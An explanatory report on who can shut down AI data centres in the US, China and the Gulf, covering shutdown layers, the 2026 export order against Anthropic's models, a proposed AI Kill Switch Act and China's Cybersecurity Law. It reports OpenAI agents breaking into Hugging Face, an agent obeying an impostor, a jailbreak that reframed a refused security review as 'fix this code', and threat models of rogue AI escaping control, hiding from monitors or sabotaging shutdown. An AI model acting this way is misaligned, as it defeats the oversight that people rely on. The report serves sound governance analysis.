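# Who can shut down AI infrastructure in China and the Gulf: state ownership, party oversight and sovereign funds compared with the United States

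## What it takes to stop a data centre, and what control by a state means

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, and the largest AI models need many thousands of them working together. Companies keep the chips in data centres, which are warehouse-like buildings with their own power equipment, cooling and network links. Anyone who can stop the machines in a data centre can stop the models running there. Shutdown power is this practical ability, whether or not it rests on a law.

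In the United States, private companies control most AI infrastructure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud computing at very large scale. The government neither owns nor manages them, so it has to act through law, contract or persuasion, and they can refuse or sue. In China, the state owns the big telecom carriers, and the Communist Party has organisations inside private technology firms. In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, state investment funds own large stakes in the leading AI companies.

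Governments might need to stop a data centre quickly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives two examples: an AI system that has escaped its operators' control and is running on its own, and a malicious person using AI for a large cyberattack. State ownership may help in such an emergency, but how quickly a state can halt the servers of a company it owns depends on which parts of the company's operations it can directly control.

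### Six places to cut

An operator or an official can interrupt AI computing at six layers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published a time for one of them, the model service. The other times below are rough estimates based on how the equipment works.

| Layer | Who normally operates it | How fast it acts | What else it takes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Model company | Under a minute | Other users of the same model, if the cut is broad |
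| Cloud control plane | Cloud company | Seconds to minutes | Other services on the same machines |
| Network | Telecom carriers, site engineers | Seconds to minutes | All traffic on the link |
| Building | Landlord or site operator | Minutes to hours | Every tenant in the hall |
| Electricity | Utility and grid operator | Seconds to cut; hours or days until backup fuel runs out | Every tenant; neighbours' voltage |
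| Chip supply | Chip makers, licensing governments | Months or years | Expansion and repairs |

The model service is the software that takes in requests and returns a model's output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring program sends Control Room the number of the suspect job. The next time that job requests output, the model service checks its permission and refuses. The delay comes from a cache, a short-term store of permissions. If Control Room breaks or someone tampers with it, requests fail until engineers restore it. The system covers OpenAI's frontier research, and the company has separate tools for taking down services to customers. The monitor can sometimes decide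 to intervene by itself, but when people have to decide, the time they take is added to the 35 seconds.

One level down is the cloud control plane, the software through which a cloud operator starts, stops and cuts off customers' machines. It matters a lot to an outsider because the operator can shut off one customer among thousands without that customer's help. Affecting only the intended target is harder than it sounds. In July 2025 OpenAI engineers sent a faulty code change to a control-plane cluster that managed mostly low-priority work but also some live services, and errors in ChatGPT's search function jumped for about 35 minutes.

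Cutting off a data centre's grid power does not necessarily stop it. Data centres have batteries that take over instantly when the grid falters, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*, and generators to back up the batteries. On 22 July 2026 a transmission line failed in northern Virginia, and data centres across the region switched to backup power automatically, which Power Magazine said counts as "a clean success" inside the buildings. PJM, which operates the regional grid, reported that demand initially fell by 2,970 megawatts. The voltage disturbance that followed cut demand by another 1,099 megawatts.

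*Incident Review Large Load Loss*, from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes a line fault after which customers' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of load at once. Grid operators had not anticipated this. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that the load stayed off the grid for hours, and that staff at many sites have to switch back by hand after a quick series of faults. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) adds that operators cannot be sure of seeing or controlling such loads, some of which now exceed a gigawatt. A utility that cuts the line to a data centre may therefore disturb its other customers while the computers keep running.

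To stop the computers, the building's own staff have to keep the generators from starting. They can also open the breakers that feed a single hall, or turn off the cooling, which makes the chips overheat and shut down automatically to prevent damage. Cutting the network connection isolates the machines but leaves them computing.

Chip supply is the slowest layer of control. Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, that export controls "govern acquisition, not operation". Researchers have proposed chips that would stop working unless the maker or a regulator kept renewing a digital licence, which would extend control over supply to machines already running. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues graded such built-in mechanisms low on readiness, meaning that they lacked working prototypes, and graded controls applied at the data centre itself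 high.

Shutdown is more complicated for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a browser or a payment account. An agent usually needs two sets of servers, one for the model and one for the program that carries out the model's instructions. Perez points out that instructions already issued can still run after the model is stopped, and that someone can restart the program elsewhere. Shutting down both sets of servers would also not reverse a payment that has gone through.

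### What an emergency would demand

Barnett and colleagues list what authorities need for an emergency shutdown of a rogue AI system. First, they must be able to find the physical hardware it is running on, for instance by tracing its internet address. They must also keep it from spreading, with identity checks at the cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms it might use to gather resources. Markets, power grids and supply chains need circuit breakers so that one failure does not cause another, and there must be measures of last resort.

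As a last resort, shutting down an AI confined to data centres would be relatively straightforward technically, according to Barnett and colleagues. Once it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could shut it down, and the options they name for research include blacking out parts of the grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Control over data centres is therefore most useful before an AI has spread beyond them.

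In an earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask what a clear chain of command for a shutdown would look like and whether a data centre has several independent ways to be shut off. A state that owns the carrier, the building and the cloud company may have a clear chain of command, but its ways of shutting off a data centre may be less independent, since one reluctant official at the top could block them all.

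### Authority, means and obedience

The term "kill switch" conflates legal authority, technical means and obedience. Legal authority is the right to order a stop. Technical means are the breaker, software command or password that carries it out. Obedience is whether the people who control those means follow the order. A government can have the authority to order something that the recipient lacks the technical means to do. In June 2026, Washington ordered the model company Anthropic to bar foreign users from two models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

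Obedience can fail even when the other two conditions are met. Perez describes a man who fell on a Boston-area escalator in February 2026, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, although the stop button was marked and anyone present had the right to press it. A system can also obey the wrong person. In another case Perez cites, an AI agent shut itself down and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only copied the owner's display name.

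Perez breaks stopping into four dimensions. *Technical affordances* are what can be interrupted, where, how quickly and with what side effects. *Interruption authority* is who may stop what, and against whose objection. *Epistemic triggers* are the evidence that justifies a stop, and *epistemic standing* is whose knowledge counts in starting or contesting a stop. The two epistemic dimensions are easy to neglect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four days to trace it to its own agents. During those four days, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack by agents that OpenAI had the power to shut down.

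Perez also tries to measure what is missing when an AI system is not stopped. Two language models coded some 1,400 reported AI incidents, of which Perez kept 1,213, and in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the gap was mostly legal or institutional in cases of informational, economic or social harm, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Few of these incidents resemble an emergency in a data centre, so the percentage is weak evidence about one, but the split suggests that new legal powers will not always help. Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments is more relevant. None of those in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, so an official who wants to act on them has to use another body of law or rely on leverage over the firm.

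### How a state holds a firm

Most forms of state control over a company reach only as far as its board. Majority ownership is the clearest example. It makes the firm a state-owned enterprise, so the state can replace the board, and the new board can dismiss the chief executive. That takes time, and owning shares does not give the state access to the control plane. The state has much more direct control over the machines when it also appoints the managers, because the manager who can call the operations room then owes their career to the officials asking for the shutdown.

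A sovereign wealth fund, through which a state invests, influences a company through its board, as other shareholders do. Its influence grows with the size of its stake and the rank of the officials who run the fund. A golden share is a small state holding, often 1%, with special rights such as a board seat or a veto. A veto alone lets the state block decisions, but not order a server hall to be switched off.

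The party committee, an organisation of the Chinese Communist Party inside a company, is harder to classify. If its secretary also runs the firm, or if engineers in the operations room are members, an instruction could pass through the committee without going to the board. Whether this happens has to be established separately for each firm.

A state can use regulation to control a data centre's operations without owning any shares in it. A regulator with a statutory power to suspend a service can order the operator directly to do so and penalise it for refusing, but must follow a procedure that involves grounds, approvals and perhaps a judge. A foreign government's export licence gives it less direct control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can attach conditions to a sale of chips abroad, such as limits on who may use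 them. Those conditions affect daily operations, but the penalty for breaking them is usually the loss of the next shipment, and the chips already installed keep running.

Engineers apply a stricter test of control than lawyers do. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) reduces the question to operational control, which is the ability to observe a system, make and validate decisions, and act on them. A shareholder who cannot see what is running does not meet the first requirement. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cautions that location and policy can make a country's control look greater than it is, and lists ownership, supply chains and the physical placement of the machines among the factors that determine control. Ownership is therefore limited evidence, because it proves who can replace a board but not who can stop the machines.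 Showing that someone can stop them takes a written power to do so or, better, a record of them having done it.

### Five questions and a 200-megawatt site

Countries differ in who gives the order to stop a data centre, on what basis, who carries it out, how fast, and who can refuse or reverse it.

This example uses an imaginary 200-megawatt data centre in Texas that joined the grid in 2026. A landlord owns the building and the generators. A cloud operator leases the halls and owns the machines, which it rents to a model company. A utility delivers the power. One night, an AI agent running at the site starts breaking into hospital computers in another state.

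The model company is the obvious one to ask first. Its safety staff can order a shutdown under company policy and carry it out themselves, within a minute if they have something like Control Room. Only their own executives can overrule them. If the company hesitates, or has lost control of its systems, the cloud operator can suspend its account under the terms of service. That takes minutes once someone has decided, and the model company can protest at once and sue later. The landlord controls the breakers and generators but can hardly tell one tenant's computing jobs from another's. Its staff would need perhaps an hour to cut power to a hall safely, and the lease may expose it to claims from everyone using the hall, so it will want a court order or a very good reason.

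The utility may be the least useful of the four, although it looks the most powerful. Texas passed a law in 2025, Senate Bill 6, that lets the grid operator remotely disconnect data centres when the grid is under extreme stress. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that this power is nicknamed the "kill switch". Large non-critical users must accept cuts when the operator sheds load to save the grid, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* specifies that this applies to users connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, which includes the imaginary site. But the order must be based on a shortage of electricity, so a rogue agent would not justify it. Under a House committee's version of the bill, Texas Legislature's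 *S.B. No. 6*, the grid operator directs the utility, which then requires the customer either to cut its load or to start its own generators. A site could therefore comply fully by starting its generators, and the agent would keep running.

Perez notes that no American AI law gives anyone the power to halt a running system. A federal official who wants the site stopped that night can look for a power in another statute, or phone the companies and ask them to stop it.

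A state's power to stop a data centre depends on which part of it the state owns. If it owns the landlord and appoints the managers, it controls the breakers and generators, but cutting the power shuts down every tenant. If it owns the cloud operator, it can shut down selected services, provided that its appointees can give orders to the engineers on shift. A state fund that owns a third of the model company has a board seat and can call the managers, but it can't shut anything down itself. A foreign government that licensed the chips can cancel future deliveries.

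## The United States: the 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 federal officials tried both of the options in the Texas example. They phoned Anthropic and asked it to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic refused, the Commerce Department sent it a letter under export law, and by late evening customers worldwide had lost access to both models.

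Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations received it for defensive security work.

### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

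The trouble started on Thursday evening, when Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday's first hours conflict, and most come from unnamed people with an interest in the dispute. An administration official told Axios that officials talked with Anthropic for hours early in the day and could not get it to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. Eastern call in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. In Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, officials say they tried to reach Dario Amodei,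 Anthropic's chief executive, and heard that he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes.

The 90 minutes would have run out at half past two, while both models were still online. The times after that are more certain. The Commerce letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei realised the letter meant taking the models offline and called Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who replied that this was the goal. At 9:26 p.m. Amazon's cloud division posted a notice about withdrawing the models, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

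The models therefore went offline about nine hours after the phone call and less than five hours after the letter. Anthropic's executives spent part of that period arguing with officials, so the engineering work may have taken much less time.

Bringing the models back took nearly three weeks. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), disagreed and asked for more. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June Lutnick let a set of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had promised to restore it on the cloud platforms as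 quickly as possible, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Amazon's platform the same day.

The government obtained commitments from Anthropic in return for lifting the controls. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick's letter lifting them recorded that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with officials on protocols for future releases.

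### An export rule used as an off switch

The June order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once. BIS usually controls exports by publishing rules that apply to every company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, to restrict sales to specific buyers in China. The Anthropic letter was far broader. According to the text published in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), it required a licence before the models could go "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends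 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order formally allowed American users to keep using the models. But under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country, which is known as a deemed export, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of every user, including its own staff, from the moment the letter arrived. Lutnick's answer to Amodei suggests that officials expected the company to cut off everyone instead. A company that had already verified its users' citizenship could perhaps have kept serving Americans.

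The letter cited two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other provision allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, so it is a poor basis for a ban that also covers Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

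A more basic doubt is whether using a model remotely is an export at all. The user sends a question over the internet and gets back only an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the server. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring such access under export law. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the House would hardly have thought the bill necessary if BIS could already control remote access.

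*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, compares chatting with Fable 5 to receiving a program's object code, the form a computer can run. The person chatting receives less. Yet giving a foreigner in the United States object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code that programmers wrote.

Commerce could reply that a rival can distil a model by training another model on a huge number of its answers, so access on a large enough scale might amount to acquiring the technology. Rozenshtein adds that the law counts as technology any information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberweapon could qualify. But that argument supports blocking particular answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could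 not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The doubters have the better case under the existing rules.

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Amazon's three roles

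Amazon, whose warning led to the order, stood to lose money from it. The company has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to a Financial Times report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Amazon also supplies computing power to Anthropic and sells Claude models to its cloud customers.

It is less clear how the warning reached the administration. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites several media reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised concerns about the model with senior officials on Thursday. A White House official told Wired that Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Friday, while the Financial Times heard that Jassy had talked about frontier models in general. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice and that it keeps the details private. Jeffrey Kessler, the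 head of BIS, would not confirm any call when a House committee questioned him in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. According to her, the researchers gave several models software containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the software for security problems, but it complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output into test scripts by hand, in several steps. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company repeated that test on eight other models, some much weaker, and all could produce the same demonstration.

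Rozenshtein quotes a much graver account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety. The public technical details favour Anthropic, but they come mainly from the company and an expert it chose. Officials say the government ran its own tests, but in June Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence.

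Amazon's status notice is the most useful document on who can stop AI computing. At launch, customers could reach Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud through either a platform that Anthropic operated or Bedrock, a service on Amazon's own infrastructure (AWS, 2026). Amazon could presumably have cut off the model on Bedrock by itself, but it waited for Anthropic. According to the notice, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions" to support compliance with the export order.

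The Commerce letter went only to Amodei, and no order to a cloud operator has come to light in the June case, although Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5. Mayer Brown warns that BIS could extend the same reasoning to other companies that sell AI through the cloud, so an order to Amazon is conceivable. Nobody switched off a data centre, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, including on Bedrock.

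### The missing federal power

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary system for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Perez notes that the order does not say who may halt a model, and that one section says it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. Commerce therefore had to rely on export law to require a licence.

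But officials did not treat the voluntary system as entirely voluntary. They complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic says the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Later in June, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. Perez finds only voluntary agreements behind that request, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight has good reason to agree. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the order.

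Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says that Commerce had to "awkwardly" use an export law against Fable and Mythos. The bill would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. It would also give the secretary of homeland security a specific power to order them to do so, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

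To meet the definition in the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company must have earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The company must also offer such a system to others, for instance as a hosted service. A cloud company that sells access to other firms' models might meet this definition, but a landlord or an electric utility would not.

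The secretary could act only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- the sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitors;
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

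A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations.

The Fable jailbreak would probably not have qualified under the bill's definitions, although the sponsors say the bill addresses the problems behind the June order. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak through testing, which the bill excludes, and nobody had died or lost $100 million. Fable 5 was also doing what its users asked, so it would be hard to call this a loss of control. The bill is a better fit for an AI agent acting on its own, but officials could act only after the agent had done something on the list, not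 when they merely expected an attack.

The bill, H.R. 9917 in the US House of Representatives, had not become law when Perez wrote in October. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### How far away is arm's length?

The US government has developed closer financial ties with American technology companies since 2025. In August 2025, Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10%, paying with $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded the company. The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in exchange for export licences. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip there if the government received 25%.

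Neither arrangement gives officials much control over a running data centre. Intel makes chips and does not run a large cloud, and its agreement gave the government no board seat and required the government to vote with the board on most matters. The revenue share depends on the government's power over licences. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes how the administration stopped enforcing a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips but kept it for certain groups of countries. Licence conditions give the government leverage over future sales, though they could also make chip company executives more willing to listen to officials.

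Procurement gives the government stronger leverage, which it had used against Anthropic four months before the Fable order. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic accepted most of this but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

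Anthropic sued, and on 27 August a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. She wrote that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers but not impose such broad penalties (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could keep a parallel designation under a different rule (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

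The California ruling also found that Anthropic has no access to its models once they are running in national security systems and cannot technically enforce its usage policy there. Anthropic therefore cannot switch off the Pentagon's copies of Claude, although it was able to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide.

Anthropic's behaviour is the best evidence that the relationship is still at arm's length, with officials unable to simply tell the company's managers what to do. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon in February and the White House in June, published its objections both times, and won a judgment against the president's directive.

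But the right to sue is worth less when the government has so many ways to retaliate. Thezvi argued that Anthropic would plausibly have won a case against the export order, but that suing would have looked like declaring war on the White House and mostly ended the chance of a settlement. One person familiar with the episode told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after this. These firms are legally independent of the government, but their independence in practice depends on how much they are willing to lose.

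### Five answers, and the Texas site again

Lutnick gave the June order at Trump's direction and needed few colleagues to agree. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal sign-off and that this one had no interagency review. The order relied on a new and doubtful reading of export law. Anthropic's staff carried it out in less than five hours, with the cloud companies acting at their request. Anthropic could refuse the phone call, but refusing the letter would have risked penalties. A court could have overturned the order, but Commerce reversed it after several agencies had approved Anthropic's changes.

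The same letter might be useless against the agent in the imaginary Texas data centre, because there is no export to license if an American company runs the agent on American servers for American users only. Most companies would probably agree to a request to shut an agent down in an obvious emergency. If this company refused, the closest thing to a suitable law is a bill that Congress has not passed.

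## China's Cybersecurity Law: what officials may order and who must approve it

American officials had to adapt an export rule to take two AI models offline in June 2026. Chinese officials would probably start with the Cybersecurity Law, which has covered the country's computer networks since 2017. The standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, amended the law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation of the amended text, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

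The law's definitions are broad enough to include an AI data centre. It defines a network as any system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information, and a network operator as anyone who owns or manages one or provides network services. Cloud companies and AI model companies are network operators, but a landlord who owns only the building and its generators might not be. The law applies only on the mainland, so it does not cover servers that Chinese firms run in Hong Kong or abroad. The Central Military Commission makes separate rules for military networks.

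The amendment added an article on AI that promises state support for algorithms, training data and computing power and calls for closer monitoring of risks. The article gives nobody the power to stop an AI system, so officials who wanted to do that would have to use the older emergency articles.

### Orders to a company

Under Article 57, after a cybersecurity incident, the authorities activate their emergency plans, investigate, and require operators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to keep the harm from spreading. Nothing limits these measures, so an official could read them to include shutting down a server hall. The article does not specify which officials can make the demand or how quickly a company must respond. A company told to contain an attack might reasonably block one customer's account and leave everything else running.

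Article 57 also requires that an incident has happened. The law defines cybersecurity as the ability to keep networks stable and their data intact by preventing attacks, intrusions, illegal use and accidents. An AI agent that breaks into hospital computers has clearly caused an incident, but a model that could help someone design a pathogen probably hasn't if it has not attacked any network.

Article 58 lets officials act earlier, when they find that a network poses "relatively significant security risks". They can then summon the company's legal representative or the person in charge to an interview (*yuetan*), and the company must make the changes they demand. Only departments at provincial level or above can do this, so a city official would have to go to a superior. An interview is much faster than replacing a board, but the executive still has to instruct the engineers afterward.

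Companies also have duties that apply without any order. Article 27 requires them to start their own emergency plans immediately, fix the problem and report it. Article 29 forbids anyone to give technical support to people they know are attacking networks. A cloud company that knowingly kept renting servers to an attacker would arguably break this rule, and under Article 66 the police could detain the responsible managers for up to 15 days. It is less clear how the rule would apply to an AI agent acting against its owner's wishes, since the article concerns help given to other people.

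Article 30 requires operators to help the police and state security agencies protect national security or investigate crimes. It does not mention a court order.

### Cutting off a region

Article 60 lets the authorities take temporary measures, such as restricting network communications in specified regions, to protect national security and public order or to deal with a major public-security emergency. It has the most demanding approval rule, because the State Council, China's cabinet, must decide on the measures or approve them. The article does not define "temporary" or set a maximum duration.

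The article grants a power over communications and does not mention halting computation. In the Chinese text, the measures are taken against network communications, though the English phrase "measures such as" could suggest a broader power. A restriction would cut off an AI agent from its targets and everyone else in the region from the internet, but a company could keep training a model inside a single data centre.

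The Chinese authorities had used this kind of power in Xinjiang, in north-west China, seven years before the legislature passed the law. Riots broke out in the regional capital, Ürümqi, on 5 July 2009, and nearly 200 people died. Two days later Li Zhi, the city's Communist Party secretary, confirmed that the authorities had cut internet connections in parts of the city to stop the violence from spreading. The cut-off soon covered the whole region, home to more than 20 million people, and the authorities also blocked text messages and international calls. The state-owned telecom carriers carried out the cut-off, but it is not publicly clear which office gave the first order or whether Beijing approved it beforehand.

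Domestic phone calls still worked, and residents could open about a hundred local websites, including those of banks and government offices. The authorities restored access in stages, starting with two state news sites in late December. Text messages and international calls followed in January, and full internet service returned on 14 May 2010, more than ten months after the riots.

Xinjiang's isolation is strong evidence that the carriers can cut off a large region quickly and keep it cut off. The servers behind the local websites ran throughout, which is evidence that isolating a region does not stop its computers.

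The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, comes closer to giving officials power over the machines. Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law refers officials to it, among other laws, when a cyber incident causes a wider emergency. Under the emergency law, the government in charge of an accident or disaster can ban the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. In a public-security emergency, officials can also take control of equipment and electricity supplies in a specified area. Legislators had fires, epidemics and riots in mind, and there is no known case of these powers being used on an AI data centre. Still, a rogue AI already causing serious harm outside the network could plausibly meet the conditions.

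### Harsher penalties for content than for security

The Cybersecurity Law lets regulators suspend a company's business, close its websites or apps, or revoke its licence. They can do so when a company sells uncertified security equipment (Article 63), serves users without checking their identities (Article 64), breaks the rules on security testing or publishing vulnerabilities (Article 65), or fails to remove banned information (Article 69). Article 68 requires the closure of websites set up for crime.

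The 2025 amendment toughened these penalties and extended regulators' power to close websites to cover apps. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) includes a report in which the legislative committee reviewing the draft recommended deleting the word "may" from a clause on suspension and closure. In CSET's translation, regulators must now impose one of these penalties, as well as a fine, for the gravest failures to remove banned information.

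A company that fails to secure its servers faces only fines under Article 61. The maximum fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) applies when critical infrastructure loses its main functions or something equally serious happens. The individuals responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan. Under this law, a company can lose its licence for leaving banned posts online but not for a security failure that disables a power company's network.

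No penalty article mentions Articles 57, 58 or 60. If a company refused an emergency demand, the regulator would probably have to argue that the company had also broken its duty to respond under Article 27. If the refusal did not lead to severe consequences, the fine would be at most 500,000 yuan, about $74,000. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day.

### Rules written for AI

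China also has rules and guidance specifically about AI, but the documents that deal with loss of control are not binding on companies.

| Document | Binding on companies? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes | Providers must stop illegal content; regulators can suspend a service |
| Human-like AI measures, 2026 | Yes | Providers must limit or stop a service that has a major security threat; regulators can order it to stop |
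| National emergency response plan, 2025 | No, it guides party and government bodies | AI security is on a list of areas to monitor |
| Emergency guide for generative AI, 2025 | No | Response steps and four levels of severity |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | No | Circuit breakers and one-click control |
| Standards for AI agents, proposed in 2026 | Not yet | Probably some means of intervening in a running agent |

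The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party-state body that regulates the internet and AI, issued the two binding measures with other agencies. Under these measures, regulators can order a stop only when the company refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. The 2026 measures have the clearer duty to stop but cover a narrow group of products. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the final version applies only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", such as AI companions, and exempts tutoring bots and productivity tools. The 2026 measures would not cover an agent that writes software or manages servers.

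Perez counts these two among only seven binding stop requirements in the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed, and describes the Chinese rules as "built for information control". They apply to a service or a flow of content, so a company that had to suspend its chatbot could go on training the next version on the same chips. Korea and Vietnam have gone further. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the developer must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in a real emergency. His survey covers only rules about AI, so it leaves out the Cybersecurity Law and understates what Chinese officials can order.

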